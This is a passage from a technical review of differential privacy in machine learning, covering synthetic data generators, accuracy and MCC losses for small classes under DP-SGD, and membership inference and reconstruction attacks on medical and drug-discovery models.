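*Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on synthetic film and product reviews, with ε at 3 and 8, came within about 3% of the accuracy obtained with real data. They were also much more accurate than classifiers trained directly with differential privacy. But the language model, GPT-2, also generated useful training data from as few as 25 or 50 private reviews. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from GPT-2's pretraining, the same difficulty as with public pretraining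 for images.

Language models seem to help less with tables of numbers and categories. Nnona gave the noisy tables to five language models that never saw a real record, and compared them with a purely statistical generator. Most of the usefulness came from the noisy tables and from a step that selects synthetic records to match them. The models contributed what they could infer from the column names.

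Image methods can also release artificial embeddings, which are simpler than pictures. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network produces to summarise an image. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) generates such embeddings and trains a small network on them. The network set new records for private training on CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, and was competitive on CIFAR-100.

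### How noise changes the size of small classes

Synthetic records can also misstate how common a disease is. Ganev and colleagues generated 100 synthetic datasets per setting and found that different methods erred in opposite directions. As ε fell, PrivBayes made the classes more equal in size, which they call a Robin Hood effect. PATE-GAN usually made the large class even larger, a Matthew effect. DP-WGAN roughly preserved the class proportions in two-class data when ε was above 0.1, but did less well with many classes.

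The Robin Hood effect comes partly from setting negative counts to zero. With Laplace noise of scale 10, an empty cell ends up with five patients on average. If the sick and healthy classes each have 200 empty cells, each class gains about 1,000 fictitious patients. The hospital's 1,000 sick and 9,000 healthy patients become 2,000 and 10,000, and the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 17%.

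PATE-GAN can fail to generate any examples of a small class. When Ganev and colleagues cut the number of eights in MNIST to a tenth of the size of the largest class, PATE-GAN generated no eights, even without the noise added for privacy. This may be because its teacher models rarely classified synthetic eights as real.

PrivBayes enlarged the small classes, but classifiers trained on its synthetic records still tended to lose more performance on those classes than on the large ones. The extra patient records come from noise and carry no information about the disease.

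### Synthetic records without differential privacy

Synthetic records made without DP can reveal whether a person's data was used to train the generator, although some companies market them as anonymous because they do not belong to any real person. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested the privacy of such records with membership inference. Their attacker trained many generators with and without a target person's record, and learned to recognise the difference in the synthetic data. With 1,000 records per dataset, randomly chosen people had almost perfect protection, but people with unusual values often did not. For one of five such patients in the Texas data, synthetic records from CTGAN gave practically no more protection than publishing the real ones.

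Instead of using differential privacy, data holders often check that no synthetic record lies too close to a real one. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that such checks are unreliable. In seven of nine combinations of dataset and generator, all 500 synthetic datasets for each target passed the checks, even though membership inference revealed substantial leaks.

Two studies on images reached different results using different measures of leakage. *SoK* (2025) found that classifiers trained on images from diffusion models often had a better balance of accuracy and resistance to attack than DP-SGD classifiers. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) compared methods at similar accuracy and found that DP-SGD protected privacy best. It measured worst-case leakage, whereas the comparison in *SoK* relied mainly on an attack that does not focus on the most exposed individuals.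 Worst-case leakage is the relevant measure for a hospital that must protect every patient.

Differential privacy's worst-case guarantee holds only if the software implements it correctly. Stadler and colleagues also attacked public versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee should remove at least 89% of the attacker's advantage. For two of the five unusual patients in the Texas data, the programs removed less than 10%. Both programs read each column's range and possible categories from the real records without adding noise, so a single extreme hospital bill could show up in the output. Taking the ranges and categories from an outside source fixed most of the leak, but a hospital with unique data may have no good outside source, and overly wide ranges make the synthetic records less accurate.

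The same study separates the cost of the noise from the cost of using a simplified generator. The task was to predict which of five mortality-risk categories a Texas patient belonged to:

| Training data | 1,000 records | 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, no DP | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 1,000 records, the generator's simplifications lower accuracy by about 4 points and the noise lowers it by another 6. With 5,000 records, the loss from the noise is only half a point, but the loss from the simplifications is still about 5.

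## How much MCC is lost and why small classes lose most

Few studies of private training report MCC. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues report the most detailed results in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, the 2024 journal version of a preprint cited above. They trained networks with DP-SGD at several privacy budgets and estimated how many training images an attacker could reconstruct at each.

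### A large and a small image collection

RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes of very unequal size. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. Ziller and colleagues merged its seven diagnoses into two classes: 1,954 images of lesions that need immediate treatment, such as melanomas, and 8,061 of lesions that don't. The table gives the average MCC over five runs, its standard deviation, and the loss relative to training without noise.

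| Privacy budget | RadImageNet | Relative loss | HAM10000 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.718 ± 0.019 | – | 0.517 ± 0.014 | – |
| ε = 10¹² (RadImageNet) or 10⁹ (HAM10000) | 0.708 ± 0.002 | 1% | 0.520 ± 0.025 | none |
| ε = 32 (RadImageNet) or 20 (HAM10000) | 0.700 ± 0.003 | 3% | 0.428 ± 0.024 | 17% |
| ε = 8 | 0.688 ± 0.001 | 4% | 0.375 ± 0.035 | 27% |
| ε = 1 | 0.650 ± 0.001 | 10% | 0.156 ± 0.041 | 70% |

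If the HAM10000 classifier flagged exactly as many lesions as need immediate treatment, these numbers would mean that it finds 61% of the urgent lesions without noise, 50% at ε = 8 and 32% at ε = 1. Flagging lesions at random would find 20%. At ε = 1, the classifier's accuracy would be about 73%, below the 80% from calling every lesion non-urgent.

The smallest losses on RadImageNet are uncertain. The noise-free average has a standard deviation of 0.019 over five runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.008. The loss of 0.069 at ε = 1 is far larger than this error, but the loss of 0.010 at ε = 10¹² is only slightly larger. The paper still reports the 0.010 loss as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.001, so either the standard deviation or the p-value is probably wrong.

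### Is dataset size the reason?

RadImageNet has 130 times as many images as HAM10000. The noise in DP-SGD depends on the product of ε and the number of records. With the same network and number of steps, HAM10000 would therefore need an ε of about 130 to have as little noise as RadImageNet at ε = 1. Ziller and colleagues point out that small datasets usually have further disadvantages. Researchers rarely shrink the batch in proportion to the dataset, so each record appears in a batch more often, and small datasets often need more passes.

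Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the two experiments differ in other ways. The skin task is hard even without noise, and noise may more easily disrupt a network that barely separates two classes. RadImageNet contains several images from some patients, and nobody outside the project knows which images come from the same patient. Similar images reinforce each other during training, which may help the network withstand the noise, but the stated ε protects only one image.

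The training settings may also have exaggerated the loss of MCC at ε = 1. Ziller and colleagues chose the network, batch size and image augmentation for ε = 8 and reused them at the other privacy budgets to save computing time. They also trained every network from scratch, because they judged that pretraining on ImageNet is not very effective for medical images and that pretraining on medical collections could leak those patients' data. Mokhtari and colleagues' results on retinal images suggest that pretraining on ImageNet can help considerably, at least at ε = 8. Training on random subsets of RadImageNet with 10,000 images each would separate the effect of dataset size from other factors.

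### The protection against reconstruction

Ziller and colleagues considered three attackers, all of whom know the model and its training settings:

- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to the model's gradient.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image but has an algorithm that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened.
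- The realistic attacker knows the size of the images but not their contents, and has to reconstruct them.

For the first two attackers, the researchers calculated upper limits on the share of images at risk. For the realistic one, they ran an attack and counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original, a measure of how alike two images look, exceeded 80%. This attacker was a malicious server in federated learning, where hospitals train locally and share only model updates. The server could dictate the network and settings the hospitals used.

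A third dataset, MSD Liver, has 131 CT scans. A network marks the liver and any tumour on each scan, point by point. The table gives the upper limits for the worst-case and relaxed attackers.

| Privacy budget | RadImageNet | HAM10000 | MSD Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.03% / 0.01% | 1.7% / 1.0% |
| ε = 8 | 0.04% / 0.01% | 1.2% / 0.04% | 18% / 3.7% |
| ε = 32 (RadImageNet) or 20 (others) | 13% / 4.0% | 22% / 0.8% | 74% / 27% |
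| ε = 10¹² (RadImageNet) or 10⁹ (others) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

At ε = 8, small datasets lose more performance than large ones and still have higher limits on the risk. Part of the higher risk comes from dataset size alone. Someone who picks one of 131 scans at random is right 0.8% of the time, which is not far below the limits at ε = 1. A random guess among 1.3 million images almost never succeeds.

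The realistic attack reconstructed every image without noise and none at any ε in the table, even one billion. Since the noise at that level did not measurably reduce MCC on HAM10000, Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent. Other researchers regard such large privacy budgets as meaningless, and Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits. Their attack depended heavily on the server's control over training. When the server had to use the real batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet instead of a single image, the attack reconstructed fewer than 5% of the images even without noise.

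For a given ε, the risk calculations assume that the attacker has chosen the settings that need the least noise. The networks in the MCC table generally had more noise, so the MCC and risk figures don't describe exactly the same training run.

### Smaller studies that report MCC

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, trained three networks to tell photographs of hot dogs from photographs of other food, with equal numbers of each. They trained a small network from scratch and trained only the last layer of two networks pretrained on public images. The table gives the average MCC over ten runs.

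| Network | No noise | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no pretraining | 0.168 | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.131 |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.689 |
| DINOv2, pretrained | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.938 | 0.929 |

The small network scored 0.030 higher with weak noise (ε = 25) than without noise. The researchers suggest that the noise reduced overfitting, but the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The network is also barely better than guessing in every column. At ε = 8 it found 34% of the hot dogs on average, down from 57% without noise, and this share varied widely between runs. Noise can therefore push a classifier towards one answer even when the classes are balanced.

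On the same photographs at ε = 8, the small network loses 22% of its MCC, ResNet50 loses 11% and DINOv2 loses less than 2%. A good pretrained network can therefore matter more than the number of private records. This case favours pretrained networks, though, because ImageNet already includes a class for hot dogs.

The same study tested a method that replaces DP-SGD's clipping and noise with an extra penalty during training. This method raised the MCC of all three networks above the noise-free level. In a separate test on handwritten digits, however, an attacker who intercepted the gradients could reconstruct an image about as well as with no protection. With DP-SGD, the attacker recovered only noise. A method that seems to protect privacy without lowering accuracy should therefore be tested against attacks before anyone relies on it.

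Faustini and colleagues used MCC to score language models on CoLA, a dataset for classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They fine-tuned about 592,000 of BERT's 108 million parameters and about 3,000 of GPT-2's 124 million, with ε from 1 to one million. Both models had a modest MCC even without noise, and it changed erratically as the noise grew. The test set has only 516 sentences, which gives an MCC near zero a standard error of about 0.04, so small changes could be due to chance. The researchers also balanced the classes in the training data by discarding sentences from the larger one, so the experiment can't show how noise affects a class that is rare during training.

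Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026), in *iGRAIL*, tested a federated system for hospital records that combines DP-SGD with synthetic data and a blockchain. They plot MCC by privacy budget only as curves, but they list accuracy and F1 for each budget. Together with the class sizes, these determine the confusion matrix and hence the MCC:

| Dataset | Records | MCC with the weakest noise | MCC with the strongest noise |
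|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.91 (ε = 125) | 0.87 (ε = 34) |
| Heart disease | 920 | 0.60 (ε = 125) | 0.36 (ε = 34) |
| Diabetes, clinical | 100,000 | 0.75 (ε = 29) | 0.74 (ε = 3.6) |
| Diabetes, prediction | 100,000 | 0.70 (ε = 29) | 0.69 (ε = 3.6) |

The noise multipliers are the same for all four datasets. The larger multiplier gives ε = 3.6 with 100,000 records but ε = 34 with fewer than 1,000, so the large datasets have a much stronger privacy guarantee. They also lose almost no MCC as the noise grows.

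On the heart data, MCC falls sharply while AUC stays at 0.88 or 0.89. The noisier classifier ranks the patients as well as before but labels nearly everyone sick. It correctly identifies 21 of the 82 healthy test patients, compared with 49 under the weaker noise. A different threshold might recover much of the lost MCC. MCC also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across three runs at the default noise level.

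MCC can rise even when the classifier finds fewer members of the small class. On the clinical diabetes data, where 8.5% of patients have diabetes, ordinary federated learning had an MCC of 0.63 and found 90% of the diabetic patients. With noise and synthetic records added, MCC rose to 0.74, but the classifier found only 63% of the diabetic patients. MCC rose because the drop in false alarms outweighed the additional missed patients. AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.94, so the ranking of patients also got worse. Because the system adds synthetic records along with the noise, the comparison doesn't show how much of the change comes from the noise alone.

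### The range of losses in medicine

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. They conclude that models often remain clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, particularly in imaging, but that ε of about 1 often causes substantial losses, with small or varied datasets suffering most. These are some of the results they collected:

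| Data and metric | No noise | ε of about 1 | ε of about 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs derived from images, AUC | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 93% | 85% | 91% |
| Recordings of disordered speech, accuracy | 99% | 88% | 95% |
| Electronic health records, AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Tabular data, AUC | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In one study of brain-wave and sensor data, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point at ε = 1, while in a study of skin photographs it fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3. In a study of tissue images, accuracy was higher at ε = 2.9 (81%) than at ε = 10 (78%), although a smaller ε means more noise, which should lower accuracy. Random variation or different training settings may have outweighed the effect of the noise.

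None of the results in the review's comparison of privacy budgets uses MCC, and many give only accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues found no information on how researchers calculated ε for 8 of the 29 DP-SGD applications they list. Only five of the 74 studies examined whether DP affects groups of patients differently. All five compared ages and sexes, and one also compared races.

### Why small classes lose most

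The liver scans show the effect within a single network. Performance here is the Dice score, which measures how well the marked region overlaps the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. At ε = 20, the score falls from 0.92 to 0.79 for the liver and from 0.28 to 0.06 for tumours. At ε = 1, the scores are 0.43 for the liver and 0.01 for tumours. Tumours fill only a tiny part of each scan, but their more complicated shapes may also contribute to their larger relative loss.

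DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise regardless of class size, so a small class has fewer gradients to outweigh it. Suppose a batch contains 900 healthy patients and 100 sick ones, and each record adds 0.1 to the summed gradient in the direction that helps its own class. If the clipping limit and noise multiplier are both 1, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 1. The healthy patients contribute 90 and the sick ones 10. A disease subtype with 10 patients contributes 1, which is no larger than the noise. Longer training helps, but the sick patients need 81 times as many steps as the healthy ones to stand out from the noise as clearly.

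This calculation depends on the number of records in a class, not its share of the dataset. The diabetes results fit this. Only 8.5% of the patients have diabetes, but that is still 8,500 people. When ε fell from 29 to 3.6 on the clinical data, the number of diabetic patients the classifier found fell only from about 1,073 to 1,058 out of 1,700.

Clipping also biases a classifier against small classes. Consider a classifier that gives all 1,000 patients in the example the same probability of being sick. In standard training, the length of each patient's gradient is the gap between this probability and the true label, which is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. The probability settles at 10%, where the gradients of the 100 sick patients (0.9 each) balance those of the 900 healthy ones (0.1 each). A clipping limit of 0.3 reduces the sick patients' total from 90 to 30 and leaves the healthy patients'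 gradients unchanged. The gradients now balance at a probability of 3.3%, a third of the true rate.

The usual remedy for unequal classes is to give more weight to records from the small class. In this example, multiplying each sick patient's weight by nine would achieve nothing, because clipping would cut the longer gradients back to 0.3. Weighting the gradients after clipping would work, but each sick patient could then change the sum by nine times as much, so the noise would have to grow to match. Faustini and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal by Xu, Du and Wu that adjusts each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts it.

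Some patients are so unusual that a classifier can recognise others like them only if it memorises their records. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, so the most accurate classifier has to memorise some of them. DP limits how much a classifier can memorise any one record. Suppose a classifier trained without any examples of a rare form of a disease recognises it 10% of the time. Under pure DP with ε = 1, adding one example can raise this to at most 27%, whatever the training method, because no outcome can become more than e times as likely. By group privacy, two examples can raise it to at most 74% and three to at most 96%. DP-SGD will usually stay far below these limits, since the gradients from three examples are tiny compared with the noise.

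The limit on memorisation is part of the guarantee, so better accounting or tuning can't remove it. More examples of the rare disease can help, and so can using public data to teach the network to recognise it before private training starts.

With very little data, a privately trained model can miss every member of a class. Benladghem, Hadjila and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Influence of Medical Imbalanced Data on Performance and Fairness*, trained a small network on 768 diabetes records, about a third of them from diabetic patients. Without noise, the network identified 51% of the diabetic patients in the test set; at ε = 1, it identified none. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the problem because they kept the learning rate, batch size and 500 passes over the data from non-private training, and that many passes require a lot of noise.

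### Unequal losses between groups of patients

The same mechanisms can affect demographic groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented classes and groups. For example, it widened the accuracy gap between black and white faces in a gender classifier. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Suriyakumar and colleagues studied chest X-rays and predictions of hospital deaths. They found that performance fell steeply and that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on predictions.

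Some later results are more favourable. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024) reports that private training on chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans lowered accuracy, especially for difficult diagnoses, but mostly did not increase discrimination by age or sex. On the X-rays, AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 at ε = 7.9. Berrada and colleagues, whose pretrained networks gave the best private X-ray results mentioned earlier, found that the gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in networks trained without DP.

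These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. In a large X-ray collection, each sex and most age groups have thousands of images, enough to outweigh the noise, whereas a rare diagnosis may have very few. A pretrained network also has less to learn from the private records of any group. A hospital can't assume that it will get the same results with its own data, especially if it has only a few dozen patients from some group. It would need to measure sensitivity separately for each group, which requires enough test patients from each.

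Reducing the noise to help rare patients would weaken privacy for some of the people who most need it. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, ran membership inference attacks on seven medical datasets, training 200 networks on random subsets of the patients in each. They looked at the 1% of records that were easiest to identify as training data. In a set of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common in this 1% as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common, and patients with cancer were 18% more common. Training with DP lowered the risk for individual patients, and a smaller ε lowered it further.

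## What the noise protects and what it leaves exposed

A privacy budget sets an upper limit on how much a classifier can reveal about one record. Researchers attack classifiers to find out how much they reveal in practice.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. It works because a classifier is usually more confident about records it was trained on. The attacker must already have the record and learns only whether it was used in training. That can be sensitive if everyone in the training set has the same disease, because membership then reveals the person's diagnosis.

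Early attacks classified a record as training data whenever the classifier's confidence exceeded one fixed threshold. This works poorly because some records are easy to classify whether or not they were in the training set. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses a separate test for each record. The attacker trains many imitation classifiers, called shadow models, on similar data, some with the target record and some without it. Suppose the shadow models trained with a patient's record give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 95%, and the others about 60%. If the hospital's classifier gives it 93%, the patient was probably in the training set.

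Researchers often score an attack by its AUC or by its membership advantage, the share of members it correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Both measures average over records, so they can hide a severe privacy loss for one person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give the extreme example of a program that publishes only whether one particular person is in the data. The program destroys that person's privacy, but in a test on 50,000 records it raises the attacker's success rate by at most 1 in 50,000.

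Real classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. When the LiRA attack was allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members as members, it identified 4% of members overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a picture of people labelled "truck". A network can predict that label only by memorising the image.

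Few researchers have the compute to train 20,000 networks. Aerni and colleagues therefore insert 500 randomly mislabelled images, known as canaries, into the training data and score the attack on those alone. With only 64 networks, this gives nearly the same result as attacking the most exposed image.

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the content of a record. An attacker who has the gradient computed from an image can start with a random image and adjust it until it produces the same gradient. Shared model updates can leak data in this way.

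To score such an attack on text, Faustini and colleagues compared the reconstructed text with the original by word overlap, longest shared word sequence and closeness in meaning. A high score doesn't always mean a large leak, because one of their attacks uses a language model to judge which sentences are plausible, and part of the match can come from that model's general knowledge of the language. A fair test compares the result with what the attacker could have guessed without the gradient.

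Reconstructing a training image requires recovering thousands of pixel values, while membership is a single yes-or-no answer about whether the image was in the training data. A small amount of noise can therefore prevent reconstruction and still leave membership detectable.

### Formal limits and measured attacks

Differential privacy limits membership inference for every record, including the most exposed one. Pure DP gives these limits:

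| ε | Highest AUC | Highest membership advantage | Highest chance of identifying a member at 0.1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

At ε = 5, the limit on an attacker's AUC is almost useless, but an attacker who wants to avoid mistaking non-members for members still misses at least 85% of members.

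Privacy auditing uses the same relation in reverse. If an attack detects a record in 99.9% of the training runs that used it and in 0.1% of those that didn't, e^ε must be at least 999, so ε is at least 6.9. The average figures from the CIFAR-10 experiment, 4% against 0.1%, would show only that ε is at least 3.7, even though those networks were trained without DP and had no finite ε guaranteed. An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee, but it can't confirm one just because the attack fails.

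Measured leakage is usually far below the limit. *Privacy in Practice* (Lange, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) cites audits that found the limit to be tight in the worst case, and other work in which actual attacks extracted much less. How closely an attack's success follows ε also depends on the data. Faustini and colleagues found that membership inference was a poor guide to the noise level in text classifiers because it relies on overfitting. They had fine-tuned less than 1% of each model's parameters, which probably left little overfitting to exploit. Reconstruction attacks followed the noise level better.

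### The dispute over very large budgets

Ziller and colleagues called it negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, since even an ε of one billion stopped their realistic reconstruction attack with almost no loss of performance.

Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, object to calling training with large privacy budgets differentially private. They note that randomised response at ε = 8 gives the true answer 99.97% of the time, which is practically no protection, and they regard even budgets between 1 and 10 as unsafe. In their view, such training amounts to adding ordinary noise, as statistical offices have long done, and only attacks on the finished model can show how much protection it gives. They also report experiments in which standard measures against overfitting gave a better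 balance of accuracy, privacy and computing time than differential privacy.

They are right about the guarantee, as the table above shows, but their randomised-response example is less informative about trained classifiers, because a randomised answer leaks exactly as much as ε allows and a classifier usually leaks much less. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether weak noise still helps.

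Aerni and colleagues ran such experiments on CIFAR-10 with five defences that have no formal guarantee. RelaxLoss limits overfitting by stopping the training error from staying below a chosen level. HAMP softens the training labels and randomises the confidence values that users see. Of the other three, one trains a student model on the predictions of teacher models, one trains a student model on synthetic images, and one learns most of the network without labels.

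When the researchers adapted the attack to each defence and measured its success on canaries, they found about ten times as much leakage as standard tests had detected. DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy, leaked less than all five defences at similar accuracy, although its ε was too large to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee. Accuracy above 91% currently requires settings with ε above 100 million. The original studies of these defences had compared them only with DP-SGD models that were less than 80% accurate, which made DP look like a poor choice.

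This is strong evidence against the claim that measures to reduce overfitting are a better choice than DP, though it comes from one dataset and doesn't cover every such measure. It also doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the noise. At such a large ε there is very little noise, so much of the protection may come from clipping, which limits how much an unusual record can change the network.

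DP-SGD with a huge privacy budget can be a good practical defence, but it has to be tested like any other defence without a guarantee. Ziller and colleagues' result at ε of one billion concerns reconstruction by one kind of attacker, so it doesn't show that the model hides who was in the training data. A hospital that uses such a budget can tell patients which attacks it tried, but it shouldn't tell them that differential privacy protects them.

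### An X-ray classifier that seemed safe without noise

In some tests, DP makes no visible difference to how well an attack works. For a master's thesis at Leipzig University, *Privacy-Preserving Detection of COVID-19 in X-Ray Images*, Lange (2022) trained networks to tell 3,616 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from 5,424 normal ones. The best network without noise was 97.6% accurate, and the best at ε = 1 was 74.1%. Membership inference barely worked on either, with an AUC of about 0.54. On MNIST's handwritten digits, training at ε = 1 lowered the attack's AUC from roughly 0.7 to 0.55. Lange concluded that the ordinary X-ray network was the better choice for anyone concerned only with membership inference.

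The contrast between the two datasets disappeared in the later paper by Lange and colleagues, who used similar networks but scored the attacks by membership advantage:

| | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, best F1 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| X-rays, average advantage | 0.23–0.25 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20–0.22 |
| Digits, best F1 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
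| Digits, average advantage | 0.19–0.21 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.17–0.19 |

If the X-ray test set has the same class proportions as the whole collection, the accuracy and F1 of these networks correspond to an MCC of about 0.93 without noise, 0.70 at ε = 10, 0.51 at ε = 1 and 0.46 at ε = 0.1. On these figures, the hospital's classifier would lose about half its MCC for almost no measured gain in privacy.

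The measured leakage is hard to trust, however. At ε = 0.1, the advantage should be at most 0.11 even by the loose limit that Lange and colleagues use, yet they measured about twice that. They suggest that the theory's assumptions about training errors don't hold in practice. A simpler explanation is that much of the measured advantage probably comes from the scoring. In the digit results, one network at ε = 0.1 was only 9.5% accurate, no better than guessing among ten digits, so it had almost nothing to reveal, but its measured advantage was still 0.14 to 0.16. The researchers ran four types of attack each time and kept the most successful, which inflates the result. If the scores can hardly fall below 0.15, they can't show much benefit from DP.

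The attacks were also fairly weak, because they used no shadow models to judge each image separately, and the scores were averaged over all patients. The X-ray network may well be safe for the typical patient, but these tests can't show whether it is safe for the most unusual one. The loss of accuracy may also be exaggerated, because Lange and colleagues trained the private X-ray networks with batches of only 8 or 16 images, while DP-SGD usually works best with batches of thousands.

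### Attacks on drug-discovery models

Membership can also be a commercial secret. If a molecule is in a drug company's training data, the company is probably working on it, and a competitor could learn this by querying a classifier the company offers online.

*Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested this risk on four classification tasks. The networks predicted whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier (859 training molecules), causes mutations (3,264), binds to a target protein (48,837) or blocks a potassium channel important to the heart (137,853). The researchers represented the molecules in six ways, such as lists of structural features, text strings and graphs of atoms and bonds. They repeated each experiment 20 times and attacked the networks with LiRA and a newer method, RMIA. Both attacks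 used only the networks' outputs.

Krüger and colleagues counted the molecules that an attack could identify as training data without a single false positive. On the blood-brain barrier data, the attack typically identified between 9 and 26 of the 859 molecules for most ways of representing them, compared with 2 by chance. In one representative run, LiRA identified 23 molecules, and LiRA and RMIA together identified 53. Allowing LiRA ten false positives raised its total from 23 to 100. The attacks identified a smaller share of the molecules in larger training sets, where only one of the two attacks beat chance.

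These networks already had the usual protections against overfitting: early stopping, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large weights. These may have reduced the leakage, but they didn't prevent it.

Molecules from the smaller class were the most exposed. In the blood-brain barrier data, molecules that can't cross the barrier made up only 24% of the total but 21 of the 23 that LiRA identified in the representative run. On the two largest datasets, the attacks identified molecules from the smaller class up to 20 times as often as molecules overall. This matters commercially because the smaller class often contains the few compounds that work.

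Krüger and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower diversity of small classes in the training data. Their training method may have added to the difference by giving more weight to the rarer class. In the protein-binding data, about 5% of the molecules bind, and each of these counted about 19 times as much as a non-binding molecule. DP-SGD's clipping would limit that influence, but it would also make the binding molecules harder to learn.

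Networks that used graphs leaked the least. With no false positives allowed, attacks on them typically identified 66% fewer molecules than attacks on the other networks, and did no better than chance on the two largest datasets. The graph networks were no less accurate, and on the potassium-channel data they were among the best. A company could therefore use graphs to reduce its exposure without losing performance, but it would have no guarantee of privacy. Krüger and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the attacks are just less suited to graphs, because both attacks use only the networks' outputs. The CIFAR-10 results are still a reason for caution, because several defences there looked safe until someone designed an attack for them. Krüger and colleagues did not test DP.

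### Personal privacy and an owner's secrets

DP would help a company hide whether it has tested one compound, but would be much less effective at hiding a whole line of research, because chemists usually make many variants of a promising molecule. By group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each compound weakens to ε = 100 for a family of 100.

General patterns stay exposed even with a small ε. Suppose a company has found that compounds with a certain structure are toxic. This finding may be the most valuable thing in its dataset, but a good toxicity classifier has to reflect it, so a competitor can discover it by submitting invented molecules with and without the structure.

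Property inference targets facts about a training set as a whole, including facts unrelated to the classifier's task. An attacker might want to know whether a third of the company's compounds belong to one chemical family. They train some shadow models on datasets with that property and others on datasets without it, then learn to distinguish the two groups by their parameters or predictions. The method resembles membership inference, but the answer depends on thousands of records instead of one.

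DP offers little protection here, as a simple count shows. If 3,000 of a company's 10,000 compounds are toxic, releasing that count at ε = 1 protects each compound but reveals the toxic share almost exactly, because the released count will usually be within 3 of the truth. Blurring the difference between 30% and 31% would require noise with a standard deviation of about 100, which means an ε of about 0.014. Noise would harm a classifier trained with DP-SGD at that ε as much as one trained on only 140 compounds at ε = 1.

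### Noise aimed at one part of a dataset

A data owner who wants to hide a pattern can try to damage the part of the data that reveals it. Campbell, Herington and White (2023), in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, propose this for datasets that could help someone design toxic chemicals. They add noise only to records whose measured property falls in a sensitive range and leave the rest unchanged. They want models trained on the data to predict badly in that range and well elsewhere.

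The researchers compared adding noise to the labels, adding noise to the features and leaving the sensitive records out, using three models of increasing complexity. The first fitted a curve to 25 points from a cubic equation, and the second was a neural network trained on artificial data with 50 features. The third predicted how readily real molecules dissolve in a fatty solvent rather than water, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. To add noise to a molecule's features, they replaced the molecule with a similar one and kept the original label.

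Label noise made the fitted curves vary more from run to run but left them correct on average, so a model with enough records can largely average it out. Feature noise did more lasting damage because it weakens the apparent link between structure and property. The model then underestimates extreme values, the ones a malicious user would look for. On the real molecules, label noise had little effect unless most of the data fell in the sensitive range.

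Leaving out the sensitive records worked well on the real molecules, and feature noise produced a similar difference in error between the two ranges. On the artificial data, feature noise produced larger errors in the sensitive range than omission did. Campbell and colleagues prefer noise mainly because an owner can adjust its strength, whereas a model trained without the sensitive records may still extrapolate to them. They recommend either omission or feature noise, with or without label noise, and consider label noise alone insufficient.

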